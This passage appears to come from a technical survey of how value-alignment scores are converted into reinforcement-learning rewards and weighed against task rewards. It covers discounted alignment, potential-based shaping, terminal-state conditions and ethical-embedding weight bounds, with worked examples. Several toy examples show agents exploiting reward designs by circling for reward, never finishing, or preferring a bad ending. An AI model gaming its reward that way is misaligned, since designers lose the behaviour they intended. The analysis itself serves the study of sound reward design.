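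Dong and colleagues then kept the model fixed and changed its *harness*, the software that gives it tools and carries out its actions. The score for a value moved by more than 1 point in 74% of the comparisons, and by more than 2 in 26%. They compare these shifts with differences of 0.33 to 1.25 between models. This exaggerates the effect of the harness, because the differences between models are between averages over many values, and averages vary less. Even so, some scores changed a lot, with GPT-5.4's score for discomfort with ambiguity rising from 4.08 to 8.48 in a different harness.

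Instructions can move the values further. Dong and colleagues gave three models a target order for five moral values that was far from the models' usual order. On average, the models put 1.3 of the five values in the right place with an instruction in the prompt, and 3.7 with a "skill" file built into the best harness for each model. Dong and colleagues warn against using such measurements as direct training targets, and want them used as descriptive audits that people supervise.

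## Turning scores into reward

To turn a score into a reward, designers have to decide when the agent receives it, whether the score comes from a formula, people's comparisons or a language model. They can reward every step the agent spends in a good state, improvements from one state to the next, or only the state in which the run ends. The same scores can lead the agent to learn very different behaviour depending on this choice.

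### Alignment as expected return

The most direct method uses the score as the reward for each step. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that this makes the agent maximise alignment, if alignment is defined as a discounted sum of scores. Their paper is about *protocols*, such as a fire department's instructions to its crews. A protocol gives every action in every state a number between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (obligatory). If we read that number as the probability of taking the action, a protocol is a policy.

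Write fₜ for the alignment score of step t on some value. The alignment of an endless path is then

A(path) = (1 − γ) × (f₀ + γf₁ + γ²f₂ + …)

The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the factor in front keeps the result between −1 and 1. The alignment of a policy π is the average over all the paths it might produce:

A(π) = E[(1 − γ) Σ γᵗfₜ] = (1 − γ) × E[Σ γᵗfₜ] = (1 − γ) × J(π)

Here J(π) is the expected return of an agent whose reward is the score. The proof takes a constant out of an average. Since 1 − γ is positive and the same for every policy, a policy with higher alignment than another also has higher expected return. This holds for each value separately, so the Pareto-optimal protocols are exactly the Pareto-optimal policies of a decision process whose rewards are the scores, one for each value.

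The result requires Markovian transitions and a discount factor below 1. For a value such as equal shares of doughnuts, the state must still include a tally.

The proof is short because the theorem follows almost directly from the definition. Sierra and colleagues had measured alignment as a plain average over all steps, and the theorem does not hold for that average. Under Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' new definition, any algorithm for multi-objective reinforcement learning can search for protocols, and any method for estimating expected return can grade an existing one.

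### Grading a fire protocol

Their example is a smaller version of the Firefighters simulation, with 400 states and five actions. It starts with a moderate fire, four people in the building, poor visibility and equipment that isn't ready. Handwritten rules score each action for professionalism and proximity. Assessing the scene, for instance, scores 1 for professionalism but −0.5 for proximity, because it delays the rescue. Pointless actions, such as fighting a fire that is already out, score −1 on both values, and so does any step that leaves the firefighter incapacitated.

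One protocol obliges the firefighter to assess the scene, then put out the fire, and only then evacuate people. With γ = 0.7, the steps have these scores and weights, where the weight of a step is (1 − γ)γᵗ:

| Steps | Action | Professionalism | Proximity | Combined weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assess and plan | 1 | −0.5 | 0.30 |
| 2–4 | Contain the fire | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.46 |
| 5–8 | Evacuate one person | 0.9 | 1 | 0.18 |

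The weighted sum of the scores is 0.83 for professionalism and 0.12 for proximity. The printed path mistakenly takes three steps to lower the fire "from 3 to 0", but a moderate fire is level 2 on the paper's scale. With two containment steps, the sums would be 0.82 and 0.18.

To find the best protocols, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues used an algorithm that computes the alignments of every Pareto-optimal policy. It found 50 such policies for the starting state. The policy with the highest proximity score has 0.74 for proximity and 0.48 for professionalism. It begins by evacuating someone through smoke without ready equipment, which injures the firefighter under the simulation's rules.

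### Averages and discounted sums

A plain average over the eight steps of the printed path gives 0.88 for professionalism and 0.51 for proximity. Professionalism hardly changes, but proximity is four times as high as before, because all the rescues happen in the second half of the path. That half has 50% of the weight in the average but only 18% in the discounted sum.

It makes sense to count an early rescue from a burning building for more than a late one. Other values may call for giving states in the distant future more weight than those in the near future, as Sierra and colleagues suggest, but a discount factor below 1 always gives them less.

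The length of a run also affects the two measures differently. A run that ends after one step with a score of 0.8 has a higher average than a run of ten steps that each score 0.5. But with γ = 0.9, their discounted sums are 0.8 and 3.26, so an agent that learns from these sums will prefer the longer run.

The factor 1 − γ was meant for endless paths, and when a run ends, everything after it counts as zero. Raising γ from 0.7 to 0.99 lowers the professionalism of the same eight steps from 0.83 to 0.07. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues treat the plain average as the case where γ = 1, but for a path that ends, their discounted measure shrinks towards 0 as γ approaches 1. The numbers are therefore useful for ranking protocols at one discount factor, but it would be misleading to compare them as grades across studies.

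### Four ways to pay for a state

The theorem covers scores on whole transitions. A designer who has a score f(s) on single states can turn it into a reward in several ways.

Suppose an agent plans roadworks in a street that scores 0 for accessibility. The finished street will have ramps and score 0.6. During the works, the agent can either close the whole pavement, which scores −0.8, or rebuild one side at a time, which scores 0.2. Both plans take two steps, and γ is 0.9.

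The agent could receive the *level*, meaning the score of each state it reaches. Its return is then

L = f(s₁) + γf(s₂) + γ²f(s₃) + …

It could instead receive the *change*, f(s′) − f(s). The scores of the states it reaches add up to L, as before. The scores of the states it leaves add up to f(s₀) + γL, because they are the same scores one step later, plus that of the starting state. Over an endless run, the return is the difference:

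L − (f(s₀) + γL) = (1 − γ)L − f(s₀)

When runs never end, rewarding the change in score ranks policies in the same order as rewarding the score itself, because every policy has the same starting score. If each transition has the score of the state it leads to, the return from rewarding the change equals the discounted alignment from the last theorem minus the starting score.

With the *discounted change*, γf(s′) − f(s), the states the agent reaches contribute γL instead of L, and everything after the start cancels:

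γL − (f(s₀) + γL) = −f(s₀)

If a run ends after N steps, no later step cancels the score of the last state, so both sums keep an extra term, γᴺf(s_N). Finally, designers can give a reward only for the last state.

| Reward | Return over N steps | Pavement closed | One side at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | L | −0.26 | 0.74 |
| Change | (1 − γ)L + γᴺf(s_N) − f(s₀) | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Discounted change | γᴺf(s_N) − f(s₀) | 0.49 | 0.49 |
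| Final state only | γᴺ⁻¹f(s_N) | 0.54 | 0.54 |

The agent loses 1 point for closing the pavement if its rewards are score levels, 0.1 points if they are score changes, and nothing under the other two rules.

If the finished street kept earning a reward equal to its level forever, those rewards, discounted and multiplied by 1 − γ, would sum to exactly γᴺf(s_N), the extra term in the second row. Rewarding the change therefore treats the last state of a run as permanent, which is reasonable for a street but less so for the place where a robot stops.

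Changes in preference can also be a misleading measure of alignment. *Measuring Value Alignment* averages these changes along a car's possible paths. A norm that makes the car always drive slowly scores 0, because the car stays safe and nothing changes. A norm that lets the car drive fast when it is safe scores about −0.22, because it can lead to an accident. These scores rank the two norms correctly, but a car that starts out wrecked and stays wrecked would also score 0.

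Another weakness of plain averages of changes is that they can become very small on long runs. If the preference is the difference between two state scores, the changes add up to the last score minus the first, which is always between −2 and 2. Over 100 steps, the average is therefore between −0.02 and 0.02, regardless of what happens in between.

### Why the discounted change cannot instil a value

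The discounted change differs only slightly from the plain change, but only the plain change can affect which policy is best. Over an endless run, the discounted change adds the same constant, −f(s₀), to the return of every policy. A delivery robot that earns more reward by racing through a crowd will therefore still race, even if f is a perfect safety score.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved this for any function Φ of the state, which they call a *potential*. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward leaves the optimal policies as they were. They also proved a converse: an added reward on transitions that does not have this form may make a worse policy optimal, unless one assumes more about the environment. (Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant is harmless too.)

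Ng and colleagues wanted this guarantee because they were working on *reward shaping*, in which designers add rewards to help an agent learn faster. Careless shaping can change what the agent learns. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts a 1998 experiment in which an agent learned to ride a simulated bicycle. It was rewarded for riding towards a goal but not penalised for riding away, so it rode in circles near the start. In Klassen's simplified version, the agent loses 1 point for every step and gains an extra 3 for a step in the right direction. It therefore gains 2 points for each step towards the goal and loses only 1 for each step back, so it can keep increasing its reward by riding back and forth. A potential that rises by 3 with each step towards the goal removes this gain, because the agent then loses an extra 3 points for each step back.

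When the discount factor γ is below 1, the rewards for individual steps can look odd. With γ at 0.9, an agent that stays in a state with a score of 0.5 receives 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.05 at every step, while one that stays in a state with a score of −0.5 receives 0.05. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stresses that single steps around a loop can earn positive shaping rewards, and that the theorem guarantees only that the agent cannot raise its total return by looping.

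Shaping can still affect how an agent learns. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as a learner that has no shaping rewards but starts with the potential as its estimates of expected return. A safety score used as the potential is therefore an initial guess about which states lead to high return. It may make the robot more careful early in training, but further experience with the task reward will correct the guess.

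This is a great advantage for people who only want faster learning. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) takes the potential from a model that reads images as well as text, and the best policies stay the same even if the model misjudges how close a state is to the goal. But the theorem also applies to good ratings. If a designer gets reliable moral ratings from a language model and uses their discounted change as the reward term, the ratings have no benefit, at least once the agent has fully learned the task.

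The added rewards cancel only if the agent loses the same potential on leaving a state as it gained on arriving, apart from the discount. Bahrpeyma reports that the potential may change during training if the program keeps these two amounts matched. A noisy rating can break the match. If a language model rates a state −0.7 on arrival and −0.9 when queried again at the next step, the difference of 0.2 stays in the agent's return.

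### The condition on final states

When a run ends, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) remains in its return, and it can change the best policy because the agent's actions help determine where the run ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings. The good ending has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while the bad one has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. The previous state's potential is the same for both, so it can be left out of the comparison. With shaping, the good ending is then worth 100 + 10γ and the bad one 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the bad ending whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.10.

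The remedy is to set the potential of the last state to zero. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each transition subtracts the potential that the previous one added, but no transition follows the last one to subtract the potential it added. Cancelling the whole shaping reward for the last transition, as Grześ had earlier proposed, doesn't work because it leaves the potential of the second-to-last state in the return.

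The condition also applies when a program stops a run after a fixed number of steps. The agent's state at that point counts as final and needs a potential of zero, although the same state can keep its usual potential in runs that pass through it.

If designers trying to instil a value respect this condition, the discounted change leaves the best policy unchanged. If they forget it, they are in effect rewarding the final state, as in the roadworks example, where 0.49 is 0.9 times 0.54.

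### The agent that never finishes

Levels give the strongest incentive of the four, but they can also trap an agent, as they did the delivery robot that stopped in the crowd. Suppose an agent is in a state with a score of 0.5, where it can either stay or finish the task. Finishing pays 3 and ends the run. With γ = 0.9, staying forever is worth

0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.81 × 0.5 + … = 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5

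so the agent never finishes. Putting the task off for a while does not help either. If it waits n steps and then finishes, it gets

5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) + 3 × 0.9ⁿ = 5 − 2 × 0.9ⁿ

which is 3 for finishing at once, 3.2 after one step and 4.3 after ten. However long the agent has waited, it gains by waiting one step more. In general, an agent stays if the score per step divided by 1 − γ is greater than what it gets for finishing. When γ is 0.99, a score of 0.5 is worth 50.

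The fire protocol avoids this problem because, unlike most handwritten scores, it limits how many times the firefighter can earn a positive score. The firefighter can evacuate each person only once, and assessing a scene that is already clear scores −1.

Scores learned from people may be especially likely to reward an agent for repeating a loop of actions. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, studied agents that people train by pressing a key for reward or punishment. In two earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers had given more reward than punishment. An agent can then often find a loop whose total reward is positive and keep repeating it. Knox and Stone call this the *positive circuits* problem.

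Nineteen people taught a simulated car to climb a hill by giving it rewards, and new agents were then trained on a model of each person's rewards. With a discount factor of γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and with γ = 0.99, 18 did. All five agents observed at γ = 1 went round in circles. The people had originally trained agents that considered only immediate reward, so they had no reason to avoid rewarding such loops.

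Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, therefore let people train agents directly in a small maze with a goal, at five different discount factors, with only seven to ten people in each group. The trainers could now see the agent circling and adjust their rewards, but 86.6% of them still created a positive circuit.

Learning scores from human comparisons does not necessarily solve the problem. If people compare only fragments of equal length, adding 0.5 to the score of every step changes none of the predicted preferences, so a learner can fit the comparisons perfectly and still produce scores that make it worthwhile for an agent to prolong an episode forever.

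### Remedies and their costs

Designers could keep the agent from standing still by giving it a larger reward for finishing. With γ = 0.9, a perfect score of 1 at every step is worth 10, so a finishing reward of 11 is always enough. But a reward that large can make the agent choose the worst possible action, which scores −1, to save a single step. If that action lets it finish at once, it gets 11 − 1 = 10. If it takes one harmless step first, scoring 0, it gets only 0.9 × 11 = 9.9.

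Lowering the discount factor also works. With γ = 0.8, staying is worth 2.5 and the agent finishes. Knox and Stone found that agents in tasks with an end generally did best with low discount factors. But a low discount factor also gives later consequences little weight. When γ is 0.8, harm ten steps away counts about a tenth as much as immediate harm. Knox and Stone note that in the extreme case, γ = 0, the trainer has to micromanage the agent, because the rewards can convey which actions to take but not the goal behind them.

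Another option is to subtract 1 from every score, so that no state has a positive score. If runs never end, this doesn't change which policy is best, because it lowers every return by the same constant. When runs can end, however, it replaces *survival bias*, the tendency of positive rewards to keep an agent going, with *termination bias*, the tendency of negative rewards to make it stop. Suppose an agent is 20 steps from its goal and each step now scores −0.5. Even with 3 points for finishing, the journey is worth −4.03, so the agent does better by driving into a canal, which loses it at most 2 points and ends the run immediately.

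*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) examines both biases in agents that learn by imitating an expert, and reports that rewards which can be positive or negative avoid them. But allowing both signs is not enough here. Alignment scores already run from −1 to 1, and the agent in the example still stays where it is because it has found a good state.

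Designers can also keep rewarding the agent after the run has ended. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) describes a method that adds an artificial state, where the agent remains forever after finishing, and learns a reward for it. If that state gives 0.5 per step, finishing is worth 3 + 0.9 × 5 = 7.5, so the agent no longer loses reward by finishing. Designers have to modify the environment to add the state, and the method works only if the state scores high enough. If it scores 0, finishing is still worth only 3. In this example it has to score more than 0.22 for finishing to be the better choice, but delivering a parcel doesn't make the street safer, so it gives no reason for a higher safety score.

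The program can send the agent back to the start for another round instead of ending the run. In their maze, Knox and Stone found that agents then generally did well at all discount factors below 1, but that the problem partly returned when the agent mostly updated its estimates for states near its current one, as many common algorithms do. The problem can also return when rounds are long. Suppose all the steps between two deliveries score 0. Delivering now and every eight steps after that is worth 3/(1 − 0.9⁸) = 5.27, slightly more than staying. If each delivery takes nine steps, the value drops to 4.90 and the agent stays.

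Rewarding the change in score means the agent gets nothing for standing still. If it finishes, it gets 3 plus the final score minus 0.5, which is positive even if the final state has the worst possible score. The drawback is the weak incentive seen in the roadworks example, where months without a usable pavement reduce the agent's reward by a tenth of a point. Multiplying the changes by 10 would restore the full penalty, but it would also restore the trap, because moving from 0.5 to a final state that scores 0 would subtract 5 points, while finishing adds only 3.

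If the agent receives only the score of the final state, it again has no reason to delay finishing, as long as the reward for the task outweighs a bad final score. This suits values that concern the result, such as whether a bridge is safe when it opens. But it permits any behavior along the way that doesn't affect the final state. The agent can close the pavement for as long as the works last, and a firefighter can take any risk that ends up injuring no one. Learning from a single reward at the end is also slow. To guide the agent, designers can add the discounted change in potential to the reward at every step. This doesn't change which policy is best, provided the potential is zero at the end.

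## Adding the value reward to the task reward

Once designers have a value reward, they have to decide how much it should count against the task reward. The simplest rule multiplies it by a fixed weight w and adds it at every step:

R = R_task + w × R_value

A policy's expected return under R is its expected return from the task (its *task return*) plus w times its expected return from the value reward (its *value return*). The delivery robot's designers used w = 1, which made the robot slow down for the crowd, as any weight above 0.71 would have.

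### How large the weight has to be

Suppose an agent can follow one of two policies. The first breaks a rule and has a task return of 10 and a value return of −1. The second keeps the rule and has returns of 7 and 0. If the value return has weight w, the combined returns are 10 − w and 7, so the second policy has the higher combined return only if w is greater than 3. At exactly 3 the policies tie, and the agent could learn either.

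Preventing a minor violation can require a much larger weight than preventing a serious one. A third policy that breaks the rule only slightly might have a task return of 9 and a value return of −0.1. With a weight of 4, the first policy's total is only 6, but the third's is 8.6, which is higher than the rule-keeper's 7. The third policy gains 2 points of task return over the rule-keeper and loses only 0.1 points of value return, so the weight has to be above 20 for the rule-keeper to score higher.

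In general, let π* be the policy that designers want, which has the highest possible value return and, among policies that achieve this, the highest task return. It beats a competitor ρ with a lower value return if

w > (J_task(ρ) − J_task(π*)) / (J_value(π*) − J_value(ρ))

The fraction is the task return that ρ gains for each unit of value return it gives up. The weight must exceed the largest such fraction over all competitors and possible starting states. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2023) uses this bound to prove that a sufficient weight exists. With finitely many states and actions, there are finitely many policies without random choices, so one of the fractions must be the largest.

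Since the bound depends on the task rewards, a weight that is safe in one environment can fail in another. If the delivery company gives 4 points instead of 2 for a fast block, the bound for the robot rises from 0.71 to 2.14, and a robot with w = 1 races through the crowd again. The bound also rises when the agent can keep gaining task reward from a violation for a long time. Suppose breaking a norm once brings a single penalty of −1 but adds one task point at every step from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted total of those points is 10, so w must exceed 10. With a discount factor of 0.99, w must exceed 100.

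### Calculating the weight

Designers can calculate the weight w instead of guessing it. *Ethical embedding* means choosing w so that every policy that is optimal for the combined reward is also optimal for the value reward. In 2022, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues published a procedure for a single value that starts from a definition of that value.

In that definition, a value consists of a list of norms, which prohibit, permit or oblige actions, and a function that rates actions from −1 (very blameworthy) to 1 (very praiseworthy). The value reward then has two parts:

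- The penalty is −1 for each norm the agent breaks, whether by doing something prohibited or by failing to do something obligatory.
- The bonus is the action's rating if the rating is positive, and 0 otherwise.

An action that is blameworthy but permitted therefore receives no penalty. The bonus rewards acts that are good but not a duty, such as charity. Some of the systems Vishwanath and colleagues reviewed have no such bonus and only penalise bad behaviour.

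The designers want a policy that breaks no norm and collects the largest bonus any policy could. If several policies do this, they want the one with the highest task return. The procedure assumes that such a policy exists, an assumption Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues compare to the principle that "ought implies can".

This assumption does not always hold. Suppose a robot can steal a loaf, for a penalty of −1, and use it to feed three hungry people, for a bonus of 1 each. If it leaves the loaf, it feeds nobody. No policy can then both keep the norm against stealing and collect the largest bonus. The value reward is 2 for stealing and 0 for leaving the loaf, so giving that reward a large weight makes the robot steal. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar separate penalties from bonuses to stop an agent from accumulating praise while ignoring norms, as they explain in *Guaranteeing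 the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier version of the work. But the procedure adds the two parts together again, so the separation gives no protection in a case like this one.

If the assumption holds, the procedure finds the weight in three steps:

1. Compute the *convex hull*, the set of policies that are optimal for at least one positive weight. An existing algorithm, Convex Hull Value Iteration, does this.
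2. Take the two policies in this set with the highest value returns. The first is the policy the designers want.
3. Find the weight at which their combined returns are equal. Any larger weight is enough.

In the example with three policies, the worst rule-breaker is optimal for weights up to 1.11, the rule-bender from 1.11 to 20, and the rule-keeper above 20. As the weight rises, the optimal policy always changes to one with a higher value return, so the policy with the second-highest value return is the last to be replaced. Comparing the two policies with the highest value returns therefore gives the threshold of 20 directly.

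The comparison has to leave out policies that are not optimal at any weight. Suppose a fourth policy has a task return of 7.05 and a value return of −0.05. Its value return is the second highest, but at every weight some other policy has a higher total return. Comparing it with the rule-keeper would give a weight of 1, at which the agent would follow the worst rule-breaker's policy.

A weighted sum can't produce every Pareto-optimal policy, which matters for other ways of combining values and task. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2023), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments*, explain that it can still produce the policy the designers want here. That policy would be optimal if only the value reward counted, so it belongs to the convex hull and some finite weight selects it.

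Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues look for the smallest sufficient weight because they want to change the agent's original environment as little as possible.

### The public civility game

The 2022 paper demonstrates the procedure on the *public civility game*, in which two agents cross a small grid to reach their destinations. Garbage blocks the learning agent's way. The agent can push the garbage aside, which may hit the other agent, or carry it to a bin, which takes longer. The other agent does not learn. It walks straight ahead, except that half the time it stands still on the first step.

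The learning agent's task reward is 20 for reaching its destination and −1 for every other step. Its value reward is −1 for hitting the other agent with the garbage and 1 for putting the garbage in a bin. The discount factor is 0.7. The convex hull contains three policies:

| Policy | Task return | Value return | Optimal for weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical: pushes the garbage aside without regard for the other agent | 4.67 | −0.50 | up to 5.2 |
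| Regimented: never hits the other agent | 1.43 | 0.12 | 5.2 to 7 |
| Ethical: takes the garbage to the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

The returns show what the agent does. A task return of 4.67 corresponds to arriving on the fourth step, and 0.59 to arriving on the sixth. The regimented agent's returns are consistent with arriving on the fifth step without using the bin in half of the runs and behaving like the ethical agent in the other half. Using the bin every time raises the value return by 0.12 and lowers the task return by 0.84, so it increases the combined return only if the weight on the value reward is above 0.84/0.12 = 7.

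Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues chose 7.1 and trained the agent with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the expected return of each action in each state. The agent learned in fewer than 1,500 episodes to put the garbage in the bin on the way to its destination.

The effect of the weight depends on the scale of the rewards. In the earlier version of the game, the value rewards are 10 and −10, and the smallest weight is 0.7. The 2022 paper mistakenly prints the earlier version's weight of 0.71 in its account of the training. With value rewards of 1 and −1, that weight would have made the unethical policy optimal.

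A larger task reward has a similar effect. If reaching the destination earned the agent 40 points instead of 20, the weight would have to exceed 13. The unethical policy would be optimal for any weight up to 9.7, so an agent with a weight of 7.1 would not even follow the norm.

### Several values in order of importance

*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* extends ethical embedding to several values that a society has ranked. The 2023 workshop paper by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues sets out an earlier form of the algorithm. The algorithm treats the agent's task as one more value, achievement, which can have any rank except the first. It compares policies *lexicographically*, which means that the policy with the highest return on the top value wins, and a lower value matters only if policies tie on every value above it.

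The workshop paper gives an example with four actions and three values, here called A, B and C.

| Action | Reward for A | Reward for B | Reward for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | −2 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

If the order is C, A, B, actions 2 and 3 tie on C, and the best choice is action 3 because it is better for A. Weights of 3 for A, 1 for B and 4 for C lead to the same choice. If the order is A, C, B, the best choice is action 4, and weights of 4, 1 and 0.5 also lead to it. If the order is A, B, C, the best choice is action 1.

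In the second case, C ranks above B but has half its weight. The weight a value needs depends on what the agent could gain by neglecting that value, so people can't infer the ranking from the weights.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist for any order of the values, again assuming finitely many states and actions. They first find weights for all the values except the top one and add the weighted rewards together. This leaves two rewards, so the bound for a single weight shows how heavily to weight the top value.

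The algorithm computes the convex hull, sorts its policies to find the best one for the given order, and then searches for weights with *linear programming*, a method for minimising a weighted sum under linear constraints. For each other policy in the hull, one constraint requires the best policy to beat it by at least a small margin. The weight on achievement stays at 1.

### The autonomous vehicle

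In the workshop paper's main example, a car drives across a grid with bumpy areas and two pedestrians, who choose at random which crossing to use. The car's achievement reward is 14 for reaching its destination and −1 for every other step. It gets a comfort reward of −10 for driving over a bumpy area and a safety reward of −10 for running into a pedestrian. The order is safety, then comfort, then achievement.

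The convex hull contains 14 policies. The policy that maximizes only achievement has returns of 10 for achievement, −20 for comfort and −7.5 for safety. The best policy for the given order has returns of 6, 0 and 0, because it takes four extra steps to avoid every bump and pedestrian. The algorithm found weights of 1 for achievement, 0.75 for comfort and 0.55 for safety, so safety has the lowest weight even though it ranks first. A car trained with Q-learning on the weighted sum learned the best policy.

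The linear program is supposed to keep the weights small, but the version in the workshop paper can't do that here because it minimises the combined return of the best policy. That policy has returns of 0 for comfort and safety, so its combined return is 6 whatever their weights are, and weights of 75 and 55 would be an equally good solution. Minimising the sum of the weights instead would solve this problem.

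The 2026 paper reports that the car behaves differently when the order of the values changes. In the workshop version, swapping safety and comfort would not change the car's behavior, because one policy achieves the best possible return on both. Ranking achievement above comfort could change it, since the car would then drive over bumps whenever this saved time without endangering a pedestrian.

Trying another order is cheap, because the convex hull already contains the best policy for every order. Computing the hull in the first place is the expensive part. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues measured the cost on artificial grids with one dimension for each value. These are the average times for grids with seven cells along each dimension:

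| Values | States | Time for the convex hull |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,401 | 6 seconds |
| 5 | 16,807 | 49 seconds |
| 6 | 117,649 | 12 minutes |
| 7 | 823,543 | 4.8 hours |

Each additional value makes the grid seven times as large, but the time grows by factors of about 8, 14 and 25, so the larger grid explains only part of the increase. The other two steps take a few thousandths of a second.

### What the guarantee assumes

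Ethical embedding takes the value reward as given. In their work on several agents, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues explicitly assume that this reward already contains all the ethical knowledge the agents need. The embedding gives any mistake in the reward priority over the task. For example, the delivery robot that earns 0.6 for every step it stands in the crowd gets the highest possible value return by never leaving, so ethical embedding would find a weight that guarantees it stays.

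Even with a correct score, the guarantee may be stricter than people want. The procedure raises the weight until the policy with the highest value return is preferred, even if its value return is only 0.001 higher than another policy's and it earns nothing from the task. This makes sense for norms that should never be broken, such as the rule that a robot sent to buy something must not steal it. It makes less sense for comfort, since most passengers would accept one bump to save ten minutes. For values like comfort, people should choose the weight based on how much task reward they would give up, instead of using the smallest weight that guarantees perfect comfort.

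The procedure also needs a complete model of the environment, with every state, transition probability and reward, and the model must be small enough to solve. If the model leaves out a high-reward shortcut that exists on the real street, the calculated weight may be too low.

Finally, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes the guarantee as holding once the learned policy is close enough to the optimal one. How close it has to be depends on the weight w. The best policy's advantage over the second-best is the difference in their value returns, multiplied by the amount by which w exceeds the smallest weight. In the civility game with a weight of 7.1, this advantage is 0.12 × 0.1 = 0.012, while the combined return is about 2.29. An agent whose estimates are off by 1% could therefore learn the regimented policy instead. With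 a weight of 14, the advantage is 0.84.

So it is safer to set the weight well above the smallest one, but a very large weight makes the task harder to learn. Suppose a robot can take either of two routes. Both carry the same unavoidable 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident with a value reward of −1, but one earns 1 more task point. With a weight of 1,000, the rare accidents give the returns a standard deviation of about 32 points, and the robot needs about 8,000 runs on each route to estimate the difference between them to within roughly half a point. With a weight of 10, one run on each route is enough for the same precision, because the number of runs needed grows with the square of the weight. Shrinking all the rewards afterwards would not help, because it would also shrink the difference between the routes.

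### Versions for deep learning

Computing a convex hull is usually infeasible in real environments because they have too many states. Researchers from the same group have therefore begun to combine ethical embedding with deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks estimate returns or choose actions. *Automated Ethical Design of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Environments* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues) presents this as a way to extend a theoretical method that worked only on small problems.

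Their work builds on the multi-agent version, in which agents with unequal abilities share a donation box and gather apples to survive. With the embedded value of beneficence, the agents learned when to donate and when to take apples, and all survived. That experiment still used a separate Q-learner for each agent.

*An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2025) replaces the exact calculations with approximations. The method first uses deep reinforcement learning to produce an approximately ethical policy for all the agents together. It then searches for the weight by repeatedly halving the range in which it could lie (a binary search). Narrowing a range of 0 to 100 down to 0.1 takes ten halvings, so the search can take a lot of computation if each halving requires training the agents again.

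The proof also no longer holds under the approximation, because deep reinforcement learning is not generally guaranteed to reach the optimum. If the agents still behave badly after training with a given weight, the weight may be too small or the training may have failed, and each problem has a different remedy. Mayoral-Macau (2025), in *Environment-Centered Design of Ethical Environments*, hopes to design environments that guide agents towards ethical behaviour whatever algorithm they learn with. A weight can make ethical behaviour the most rewarding option under any algorithm, but some algorithms may still fail to find it.

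## Combining values and task without a weighted sum

Ethical embedding finds a weight that gives the value priority over the task. Designers often want a compromise instead, but some compromises aren't optimal under any weight. Suppose an agent can choose among three policies with (task, value) returns of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). All three are Pareto-optimal, and a designer who wants some of both would pick (4, 4). With a weight of w on the task and 1 − w on the value, the totals are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. The larger of the first two is always at least 5, so no weight makes the balanced policy optimal.

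On a graph of the two returns, the balanced policy's (4, 4) lies below the straight line between (10, 0) and (0, 10), so at least one end of the line has a higher weighted sum, whatever the weights. If the balanced policy had returns of (6, 6), it would lie above the line and have the highest sum under equal weights.

### Tossing a coin between policies

The three policies are *deterministic*: they always take the same action in the same state. If the agent instead tosses a coin before each run and follows the (10, 0) policy on heads and the (0, 10) policy on tails, its expected returns are (5, 5), which beats (4, 4) on both objectives. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) shows that once designers allow such mixtures, they can achieve every Pareto-optimal combination of returns by mixing policies that a weighted sum can find. According to *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal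 Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), some randomised policy always does at least as well as the best deterministic one on fairness measures that favour balance.

Still, a weighted sum does not favor the even mixture. At equal weights, both extremes and every mixture of them total 5, and the slightest change in the weights gives one extreme the highest total. The mixture is also balanced only on average. If the value is pedestrian safety, the learner ignores it completely in half of the runs. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) mentions a water management problem in which some situations rule out random policies.

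Other scalarisations do select (4, 4) from the three deterministic policies. The worst-case rule, which *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) studies alongside the weighted sum, selects the policy whose lowest return is highest. The lowest returns are 0, 0 and 4, so it selects (4, 4). The Tchebycheff rule, which *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) recommends, uses the shortfall of each return from the best that any policy achieves on that objective. It selects the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. The largest shortfalls are 10, 10 and 6, so it also selects (4, 4).

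These rules are harder to train with. Vamplew and colleagues stress that a non-linear rule has to apply to the whole return, not to the reward at each step. Without discounting, an agent that earns (2, 0) on one step and (0, 2) on the next has a worst-case score of 2 for the run, but 0 for each step. The best next action can therefore depend on the rewards earned so far, so the agent's state needs to include their running total.

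### A minimum for the value

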